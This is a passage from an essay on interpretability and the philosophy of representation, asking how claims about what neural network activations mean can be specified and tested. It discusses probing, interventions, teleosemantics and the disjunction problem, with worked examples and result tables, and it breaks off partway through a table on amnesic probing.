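# Specifying and verifying what neural network representations and outputs mean

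## What has to be specified before a meaning can be checked?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. Networks recognise images, play games and write chatbots' replies. Researchers in interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, often report that some of the numbers inside a network represent something, such as the position on a game board or the mood of a product review. These reports matter to anyone who wants to know how a system works and whether to rely on it, but they tend to be vague. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

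Part of the trouble is that the word "representation" has more than one meaning. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers use it for any internal encoding of data that a model can work with, while philosophers usually also require the state to play the right kind of role in the system and to be about something. Either usage is fine on its own, but it is a mistake to collect evidence that a state is a representation in the engineers' sense and then conclude that it is one in the philosophers' sense.

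### Numbers in, numbers out

Every input reaches a network as numbers. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, becomes a list of 784 brightness values. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies these values by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. With inputs 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 2 and −1, a unit gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A layer has many units, so it produces another list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. The last layer of the digit network outputs ten scores, one per digit. A language model outputs a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the program picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

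Training adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. In ordinary training, nobody decides what a particular number computed between the input and the output should stand for, so people have to find out afterwards.

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. An activation between input and output is also called a hidden state. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, several hundred numbers fix a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance and direction still make sense in it. Adding the same list of numbers to any activation moves its point in the same direction, and much of the evidence about meaning concerns such directions.

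### Two pairs of shapes

One example is a task from animal psychology that goes back to work by David Premack in 1983. An image contains two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "same" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. A circle and a star next to a square and a triangle get the answer "same", because the shapes differ in both pairs. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, pigeons have not shown success, and two-year-old children succeed only with some symbolic help.

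The obvious procedure is to work out whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. A system that works this way needs something like "the first pair matches" partway through its computation, although neither the image nor the answer contains those words.

Some cognitive scientists doubted that standard networks could learn relations like this in a general form. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) traced the failures to particular ways of encoding the objects rather than to networks in general. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested models on a closely related task. They gave each model two sample images under a made-up name and asked whether the name also applied to an image with the same pattern but new objects, or to one with the same objects but a broken pattern. The best current models,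 GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the image with the same pattern 100% of the time, but we can't tell from that score what their internal activations mean.

The most useful experiment on the middle is in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024). It used vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and carry a separate list of numbers for each patch from layer to layer. The images combined 16 shapes with 16 colours, and two objects counted as matching only if they had the same shape and colour. The best networks, which had already been trained on large image collections, got at least 97% of new images right.

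### The parts of a meaning claim

The vehicle is the physical or numerical item that carries a meaning, such as the ink of the word "Paris" or a direction in a network's activation space. The content is what the vehicle is about, which for the word "Paris" is the city. A chemist could analyse the ink completely without learning anything about the city. Similarly, reporting a direction's length and its angle to other directions does not yet specify its content.

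A meaning claim links a vehicle, the part of the network that carries the meaning, to a content, what that part stands for. To be checkable, the claim must also specify the range of inputs for which it is supposed to hold and a test it could fail. For the network of Lepori and colleagues, a full claim might be that a certain direction in the layer 5 activations of the patches a pair occupies (the vehicle) stands for "this pair matches" (the content), for images made from a specific set of 16 shapes and 16 colours (the range). The claim would be in doubt if pushing a matching pair's activations in the "different" direction left the network's answer unchanged (the test).

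Naming the vehicle is hard because networks usually spread information over many units at once, so a single unit, the natural choice, may not be the vehicle. Geiger and colleagues describe a network for the pairs task in which no grouping of individual units matched the two-step procedure. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, that is, choosing new axes for it.

People most often leave out the range of inputs over which the meaning is supposed to hold. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who passes the task with shapes and faces and then fails with arrows. The sensible conclusion is that the child's inner state stood for sameness only within a limited domain. Real networks show similar limits. A network that Lepori and colleagues trained from random weights with two extra objectives scored 94.1% on familiar combinations of shape and colour but 77.4% on new ones. When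 Minegishi and colleagues added random variation to colours and sizes, while keeping every red object red and every small object small, Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, fell from choosing the pattern about 75% of the time to about 50%, the rate expected by chance. Li and colleagues speculate that for general-purpose systems, claims restricted to part of the input range are the most anyone can hope for.

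The philosopher Jacqueline Harding ties her criteria for representation to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that narrowing claims in this way makes them much less general and so less able to explain anything. The objection is fair and gives a reason to test on wider ranges, but it doesn't justify leaving the range unstated.

The rules of the test have to be fixed in advance. If a researcher may use any function to translate activations into contents, then, as Li and colleagues observe, the content can be defined as whatever the function returns, and the claim is true of every network. They therefore require the function to come from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand, such as linear functions, which only multiply by fixed numbers and add. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that such an experiment tests two hypotheses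 together, one about which information is present and one about its format. If the translation fails, the information may still be there in another format.

### Four claims about one hidden state

Take the activations of the patches under the first pair. Someone could claim any of the following:

1. The state correlates with the first pair matching.
2. The network uses the state to arrive at its answer.
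3. The state is about the first pair matching.
4. The network's output says that the first pair matches.

Correlations are easy to find. Baker and colleagues describe a most permissive notion of representation, in which any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. In the pairs experiment, Lepori and colleagues fitted a probe, a small model that predicts a property from activations, to each layer. From about layer 5 onward, the probes predicted almost perfectly whether a pair matched. This is real information about the network, but the pixels of the image also determine whether the pair matches, and nobody thinks the pixels are the result of a comparison.

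To test whether a network uses the information in a state, change the state and see how the answer changes. When Lepori and colleagues added the "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair at layer 5, the network reliably behaved as if the pair didn't match. As a control, they added the direction for the relation the pair already had, which had little effect. In deeper layers the probe still worked but the intervention didn't, so the information can be decoded there, but this test no longer supports the claim that the network uses it. The network may still have kept the information for later use. In the same experiment, attention shifted to background patches after layer 6, and the later computation may happen in those patches.

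The claim that the state is *about* the pair matching requires still more, because a state that is about something can be wrong about it. Geiger and colleagues, following Harding, require that the state carries the information, that the system uses it, and that the state could misrepresent. Suppose two slightly different hexagons put the network into its "match" state and the network gives the wrong final answer. If the state is about the pair matching, it misrepresents the pair, which explains the mistake. But one could equally say that the state is about the pair looking alike to within a few pixels, in which case it was correct and the error arose later in the network. Both descriptions fit the same correlations and interventions. Philosophers have rival theories about how to choose between them.

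*Representation in large language models* leaves the possibility of error out of its definition of representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. But a claim about meaning is hard to use if no state of the network would count as a mistake, because people want to know what a state means largely so that they can notice when it is wrong.

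The network of Lepori and colleagues can't satisfy the claim about the output, because it outputs only "same" or "different" for the image as a whole. A correct output also doesn't show that the steps before it were correct. If both pairs match and the network registers both as different, the two errors cancel and the answer is still "same". A chatbot can be asked directly whether the first pair matches, but it could reply that it does without having the hidden state that a researcher has in mind. Minegishi and colleagues found attention heads, components that move information between positions in the input, that push open models towards the pattern when they answer immediately. When the same models reason in writing first, they reach the pattern by a route that doesn't depend on those heads. So a true sentence in the output is weak evidence about any particular internal state.

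### Samples, proofs and where the standard comes from

All the results so far come from samples. With 16 shapes and 16 colours there are 256 possible objects, and four objects can be combined in 256⁴ ways, or about 4.3 billion, without counting differences in position and image noise. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 combinations at random and the network gets every one right. The researcher can then conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That is a good result, but the network could still fail on more than a million combinations. The bound also applies only to images drawn in the same way, and someone who searches for failures may find them quickly.

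Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property, called its specification, for every input in a stated set. The program that looks for the proof covers many inputs in one calculation instead of running them one at a time. For example, it might let each pixel vary between two limits and calculate how far the output could move. The result tables of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) list such problems individually and use "unsat" to mean that no counterexample exists.

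A proof shows that a claim holds across the whole range, but it doesn't turn a weaker claim into a stronger one. Proving that the hidden state lies on the "match" side for exactly those images in which the first pair matches would establish a correlation without exceptions. It would not show whether the network uses the state or whether the state is about the match.

Testing and proof both require someone to define what counts as correct, and that definition can't come from the network. If "the pair matches" only means that the hidden state lies on the match side, then the state is correct by definition for every pair, including the two hexagons. Li and colleagues make this point by drawing the world as a separate item in their diagrams. The world produces the input through a means of observation, such as a camera, and the network receives only the input. A claim about meaning has to relate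 the hidden state to the world, not just to the input.

This is easy for the pairs of shapes, because the program that drew each image has a record of what it drew. Photographs have no such record, so the only available standard is usually what human labellers say, and whether two worn mugs are "the same" also depends on why one is asking. For properties such as being grammatical or socially toxic, Li and colleagues accept that this side of the comparison may have to be defined without mathematics.

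### Parts or the whole

How a claim should be written also depends on whether a single state has a meaning that can be stated by itself. On a compositional account, the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. The state for "both pairs stand in the same relation" would get its meaning from a state for the first pair, a state for the second, and the operation that compares them. A researcher could check the parts one at a time, then the states built from them. The pairs experiment gives some support to this account, since the same "match" direction worked for pairs with quite different shapes and colours.

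On a holistic account, the meaning of a state depends on its relations to the whole system of representations. The direction would mean "match" only because of its relation to other directions and what the later layers do with it. The same numbers in another network might mean something else or nothing. A compositionalist can agree that the rest of the network matters for how a part *gets* its meaning. The two sides disagree about whether, once the network is fixed, a list of parts with one meaning each, plus rules for combining them, would fully describe what the network's states mean.

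## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another?

Imagine a network that controls a dog flap. A camera photographs whatever is outside, and the flap opens when one of the network's internal states, D, is high. D becomes high when the animal is a dog, but also for some foxes at night. We could say that D means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or that it means "dog or fox at night" and is never wrong. Both descriptions fit every photograph and activation, so recording more activations won't show which is correct.

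This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1987. (A disjunction is a statement with "or" in it.) Landau and Keren describe a related problem with the chain of causes that leads to such a state. The dog, the light reflected from its coat, and the pattern on the camera's sensor all cause D, so anyone who says that D is about its cause must also say which cause.

### Information

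On the simplest theory, a state is about whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, and D carries information about dogs in the same way. But suppose D is high on 100 occasions, 95 times for a dog and 5 times for a fox at night. "Dog" is then correct 95 times and "dog or fox at night" 100 times. If D means whatever it correlates with best, it means "dog or fox at night" and can never be mistaken. If a weaker correlation is enough, D means "dog", but also "animal" and "something with fur".

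Fred Dretske, who tried to build a theory of content on information, explained error by appealing to a learning period. On his account, if only dogs came to the flap while the network was learning, D acquired the content "dog" then, and a fox that comes later triggers it by mistake. But a fox at night would have triggered D during the learning period too, and it seems odd for D's meaning to depend on the fact that none happened to come by.

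Fodor himself proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Foxes trigger D only because dogs do, since the network learned to respond to ears and tails from pictures of dogs, but dogs would trigger D even if foxes never did. On this account, D is about dogs. But an engineer could retrain D to stay low for dogs and high for foxes. D's response to foxes would then no longer depend on its response to dogs, so a defender of Fodor has to explain why that change doesn't count.

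### What the state is for

Error is easier to explain if a state has a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump any. Teleosemantic theories derive content from function, and in Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, functions come from evolutionary history. On this approach, D has the function of responding to dogs, and it fails when a fox sets it off.

To find out what a state is for, Shea looks for internal states that have a usable relation to the world, such as correlation, and that help a system perform a task. The process that stabilised the behaviour determines the task. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates this with Shea's example of a frog that snaps at small black flying things. The snapping survived because those things were usually flies, or usually food, and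 not because they were small and black, so a frog that catches a small black thing of another kind has failed. But this history fits "fly" and "food" equally well, so it doesn't settle which one the frog's state is about.

Learning from feedback can determine what an internal state is about, just as evolution can. Suppose people labelled the training photographs, and training changed the network's weights whenever the flap opened for something without the label "dog". If the labellers could tell dogs from foxes, D's responses succeeded in training because the animals were dogs, so its response to the fox is an error. If the labellers mistook foxes at night for dogs, training favoured a response to anything that looked like a dog to them, so D's response to the fox is not an error, even though the finished network could be identical in both cases.

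Teleosemanticists also disagree about which mechanism's function matters. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that Karen Neander emphasised the mechanism that produces a state, while Millikan emphasised the mechanism that uses it. At night the camera delivers a dim outline, and the early layers respond to it exactly as they did in training. Neander's followers usually don't count this as misrepresentation, because the fault lies in the surroundings. On Millikan's approach, what D represents depends on what the flap needs when it uses D, which is for a dog to be there.

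The best-known objection to all these theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. In the network version, a random number generator happens to produce the exact weights of the dog-flap network. The copy opens the flap for the same animals, but no dog or label played a part in its history, so on these theories its D has no function and is not about dogs. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this for a brand-new duplicate, but holds that its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. A network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so the copy might never learn. Its owner might still keep it because it works, and Harding points out that less successful models soon fall out of use, which is a kind of selection.

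Nobody is likely to encounter such a copy, so one could accept the odd conclusion about it. A more practical problem is that no test on the finished network could distinguish the original from the copy. If history determines content, a researcher needs the training records as well as the activations to establish what a state is about.

Functions can also change. Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and is now used for reading. If the owner retrains the flap network to let foxes in, D's response to a fox eventually stops being a mistake, but there may be no exact moment when it does.

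### What the state does, and what it resembles

In causal-role theories, developed by Ned Block among others, a state's role in the system determines its content. Some versions make the meaning of each state depend on its relations to all the others. These theories avoid the Swampman problem because they give the accidental copy the same contents as the original. But D has the same effects inside the network whether a dog or a fox triggered it, so its internal role can't distinguish the two. Extending the role to include causes outside the network doesn't help, because foxes at night are among those causes. Harding cites Block's argument that such extended theories have two factors, an internal role and a separate link to the world. The disjunction problem then applies to that link.

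Geiger and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with causal abstraction, in which a simpler causal model responds to interventions as the network does. A model with a variable for "dog" fits the flap network well, but one with a variable for "dog or fox at night" fits it perfectly. We can say that the network makes a mistake only if we prefer the model that fits less well. They suggest that the simpler "dog" model may predict better in general, or that the larger system may correct the network's response as an error, which looks a lot like function.

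The remaining family of theories appeals to structural correspondence, which is how a map represents a city. On these theories, internal states are paired with things outside so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, rats have cells that are each active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the connections preserve the layout. In the flap network, dogs might produce activations close to those for wolves and far from those for cars. If a fox at night produces an activation among those for dogs, that activation is in the wrong place relative to the others.

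The weakness is that correspondences are very easy to construct. If we pair any ten activations with any ten asteroids at random, and call two asteroids "related" whenever their paired activations are close together, the match is perfect but worthless. Requiring a real relation, such as distance between the asteroids, rules out this trick, but a match could still arise by coincidence.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) proposed that large models develop similar internal structures because they are all approximating the same reality. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 reply in which Gröger and colleagues showed that chance matches become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared. Even a genuine similarity between two models doesn't establish what either model's states are about.

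Defenders therefore add that the system has to exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this into two conditions. Processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, which rules out relations such as slight differences in colour between neurons. The match with the outside structure must also help to explain why the system succeeds, which rules out the asteroids. But success is relative to a task, so this theory needs a standard of success, just as the causal-role theory needed one to distinguish "dog" from "dog or fox at night".

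### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes a test for each of three criteria (information, use and possible misrepresentation) that most of these theories include in some form. She doesn't choose between the theories.

A probe can test whether activations carry information about something. If half the photographs show dogs, then without the activations there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog. A probe's average error, measured in bits, is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. So if a probe has an average error of 0.1 bits on new photographs, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a dog.

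To test for use, the researcher intervenes on the activation so that successful probes for "dog" become uncertain, while probes for other properties, such as brightness, keep giving the same predictions. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. In Harding's language example, a model continuing "the man with the children" assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". Removing the information about singular and plural should move these probabilities towards 50% each. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was", the intervention probably damaged something else.

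To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The proposed explanation is that an internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this by shifting that state towards "noun" and changing nothing else. If the explanation is right, the model should give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

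To run the same test on the flap network, we would lower D when the fox is outside, and the flap would stay shut. If the flap is meant only for dogs, this improves the output, so D had misrepresented the fox. But if the flap is meant for foxes too, the same intervention makes the output worse. Harding says openly that she stipulates the task. She wants a notion of representation that researchers can use whether or not anyone works out how states come to be about the world. That is a sensible choice for an experimenter, but whoever specifies the task has already decided whether D represents "dog" or "dog or fox at night".

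This is the main reason the third criterion is the hardest to test. A researcher can look for information in D, and for D's effects on the flap, without deciding what D ought to be doing. It can also be hard to locate the error. Suppose D means "four-legged animal with pointed ears", and the mistake is that a later layer opens the flap based on D alone. Lowering D would still keep the fox out, so the improvement doesn't prove that D was the state in error.

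*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the three criteria but takes the third to mean that one can causally intervene on a representation. This version is much easier to satisfy and is too weak, because one can set any number in a network to any value, and it doesn't follow that the new value is false.

### Can training give a language model's states a function?

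Language models are a harder case because many of them learned only from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take over one side of the conversation. It has never come across a coconut, and intuitively its messages aren't about coconuts, even if they include the word.

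Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can supply what the octopus lacks. They require both a causal connection to the world and a history that gives the system a function involving the world. The causal connection runs through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they heard of it from others, and a model is one more link in that chain. Williams doubts that the link carries much information, since people constantly write about coconuts that are absent or fictional. The same is true of what people read about uranium. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a human reader can also draw on many concepts that came from direct experience, and a text-only model can't.

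Function is the more important part of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. A model trained only to predict the next word succeeds when it predicts the text correctly, whether or not the text is true. Many chatbots are then trained further. People rank answers, partly for truthfulness, and the model's weights are adjusted to favour the answers people prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model has the function of producing true statements, so it fails when it produces a false one.

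Williams agrees that the two kinds of training impose different standards, and gives an example in which a model meets only one of them. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" still predicts text well, but it no longer names the capital correctly.

The argument is weaker where the people ranking the answers can't check them, because training then favours whatever looks true to them. The model is then like the flap network whose labellers mistook foxes for dogs. Also, a particular state inside a model doesn't automatically share the function of the whole model. As Williams notes, a model whose task is only to predict text might still use an accurate internal map of the world, for instance to work out what someone with poor geography would write.

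Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can supply a temporary function. Someone might show a model a few colour names with their numerical codes and ask for the next code. The model's answer is then right or wrong regardless of what text would usually come next. However, the weights don't change, and Harding thinks it is unclear whether this counts as the kind of learning that stabilises a function.

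Adding a camera wouldn't settle what a model's internal states are about either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict complete recordings of what millions of people see, hear and do. It would have far more information about the world than a text-only model, but its task would still be to predict recordings.

Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers construct, and not the world directly. This is compatible with some of the model's internal states being about the world.

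### Can structure learned from text be about the world?

Models trained on text contain structures that match the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard colour space and found a modest but statistically significant match. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't accept that such a match is enough to determine what an internal state is about, except possibly for words like "and", whose meaning consists entirely in how they combine statements.

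But the text has a similar structure. People tend to use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model that had learned only how the words are used would show the match as well. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which Williams discusses, is ambiguous in the same way. Adding a particular list of numbers to a model's activations changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and adding the same list changed "China" to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model's processing was sensitive to a relation between activations. That relation might correspond to the relation between countries and their capitals, or to a statistical relation between their names.

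Williams proposes a way to test whether a model's activations represent the real relation between countries and their capitals or a pattern in the text. The two should differ in cases such as Australia, which people probably mention together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could shift the activations towards the real relation, then separately towards the pattern in the text, and see which shift improves performance more. Performance should mean giving probable words if the model has only learned to predict text, and giving true answers if it has had further training on truthfulness.

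In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) moved activations for city names towards or away from the city's true coordinates. Moving them away made two models much worse at naming a city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. This is decent evidence that the models use something like a map. But as Williams points out, Chen and colleagues didn't try the rival shift towards patterns in the text, and they scored the answers for truth although both models had learned only to predict text. Text alone may therefore give a model states that are about places, but no experiment has yet ruled out the alternative that those states are about patterns in the text.

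### Does the explanation assume what it should explain?

Some philosophers reject this whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière offer only another description of how representations relate to the world, and that a description is not itself a connection to the world. That is true, but it doesn't refute their account, because a description can be accurate without being the thing it describes. Whether their account succeeds depends on whether the causes and functions it describes exist and are enough to connect representations to the world.

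Wu (2026) makes a more careful objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, and argues that the major theories, including teleosemantics, rely at some step on a system already organised to represent. For example, Dretske's learning period is supposed to turn a state that merely correlates with dogs into one that has the function of indicating dogs. But according to Wu, the state can acquire that function only if the system already has the right causal organisation to respond to it.

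This charge looks weak when applied to the flap network. Training starts from random weights and changes them by arithmetic, and one can describe every step in terms of photographs, labels and numbers without saying that any state means anything. The labels do come from people who already have the concept of a dog, so this account doesn't explain how meaning first arose. But Wu also separates that question from the question of what determines the content of a state that does represent something, and the choice between "dog" and "dog or fox at night" is part of the second question.

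Wu's standard for what counts as a representation is harder to meet. Among other things, it requires a mistake to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. The flap network doesn't meet this standard, because nothing in it registers that a fox has come in. A teleosemanticist can reply that a frog may never register that it swallowed the wrong thing either, yet calling the snap an error still helps explain why the frog goes hungry. The flap's owner could bring the network closer to Wu's standard by putting a second camera in the kitchen and having the network retrain itself whenever a fox appears there. A teleosemanticist would say that D could be wrong about foxes even before the second camera was added, while on Wu's standard it could not.

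## What does it show when a property can be read from a network's activations?

On most theories of content, a state has to carry information about whatever it represents. Researchers usually look for that information with a probe, as Lepori and colleagues did in the pairs experiment. A successful probe is good evidence that some activations are correlated with a property. It is weaker evidence that the network computed the property, because the probe's score also depends on what the probe learned and on how the researcher described the property.

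### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, records the activation for each word at one layer, and labels each word with its part of speech. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, keeping the model's weights fixed. Finally, the researcher tests the classifier on new sentences, because it could get the training sentences right by memorising them.

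A linear probe calculates one score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation, W is a table of weights with one row per label, and b is a list of constants. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. With two labels and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Fitting the probe means adjusting W and b to make the average loss over N labelled words as small as possible:

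loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The word adds 0.18 bits to the sum if the label with probability 0.88 is correct, and 3.1 bits if the other label is correct. A non-linear probe has at least one extra layer of units between the activation and the scores, so it can learn more complicated rules than a linear probe can.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to pick out names of people, places and so on. It labelled 93.5% of words correctly, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%, so the probe improved on that baseline by only 7.4 percentage points.

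### Has the probe just learned the task?

A probe for parts of speech might succeed because the network has worked out the grammar of the sentence. But the activation might only identify the word, and the probe might have learned by heart that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can only do well on this control task by learning the tags word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

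selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Several probes were tested on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that also depends on the rest of the sentence.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One extra layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
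| One extra layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first, but more selective (31.4). The first layer's probe may be more accurate because words are easier to identify from that layer.

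Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks on the grounds that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests favoured it. Random tags don't guarantee that the activations are useless for the control task, because an activation that identifies the word already supplies most of what a probe needs.

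*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the property. I would be more cautious, because a probe for nouns might achieve high selectivity by detecting that the previous word was "the".

ontrols therefore have to target the particular correlate that someone suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a good example. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state comes. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained new probes on them. They scored probes by how reliably they ranked successes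 above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain the result.

### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also think that the usual preference for simple probes is a mistake. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations carry, researchers should use the best probe they can train. The quantity they want is the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

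I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. As in Harding's test for information, subtracting a probe's loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a probe with lower loss gives a higher bound. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the loss of a probe on BERT was 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least roughly 3.38 bits.

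But the same reasoning implies that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech, T, as the sentence they are computed from. Let S be the sentence and f(S) its activations. Processing can lose information but can't add any, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)). Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle some function recovers the sentence from the activations. That function is also a kind of processing, so I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; S), and the two quantities must be equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English rather than about BERT.

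Real probes are far from perfect, and they measure something closer to how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In theory it can't do worse, because its activations also determine which word is present, but the probes had too little data to exploit this. Even for grammatical relations such as subject and object, which depend more on the sentence, BERT's advantage was at most about 12%.

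So the probe has to be limited in some way, and so do interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unrestricted alignment maps, even an untrained language model can match a chosen algorithm perfectly. Running the same kind of probe on the input also helps. Li and colleagues call a model of the world "learned" only if an equally simple function can't read it directly from the input. This condition is hard to meet, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital.

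### How hard is the property to extract?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations are clearly organised by part of speech, a short message is enough, because Bob can predict most labels himself.

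In the version that is easiest to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help from a probe, which costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for each of the 45 possible tags' occurrences. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to shorten the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

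L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the message longer, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

Accuracy and message length can give opposite results, as they do for ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without using the rest of the sentence. A probe on that layer scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. But the message took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

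Message length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones, probe accuracy on parts of speech in the next layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the message grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Message length is probably the best purely correlational measure. It still depends on which family of probes Alice and Bob choose, and a property can be easy to extract even if the network doesn't use it.

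### Removing the property

Elazar and colleagues tested use by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words. They first trained a linear probe for the property and then erased the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the calculation is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

where w · h is how far the activation extends along w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so they trained another, erased its directions too, and continued until a linear probe did no better than guessing the most common label.

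Erasing many directions could damage any network, so a control experiment erased the same number of random directions instead. Before any directions were erased, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
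| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

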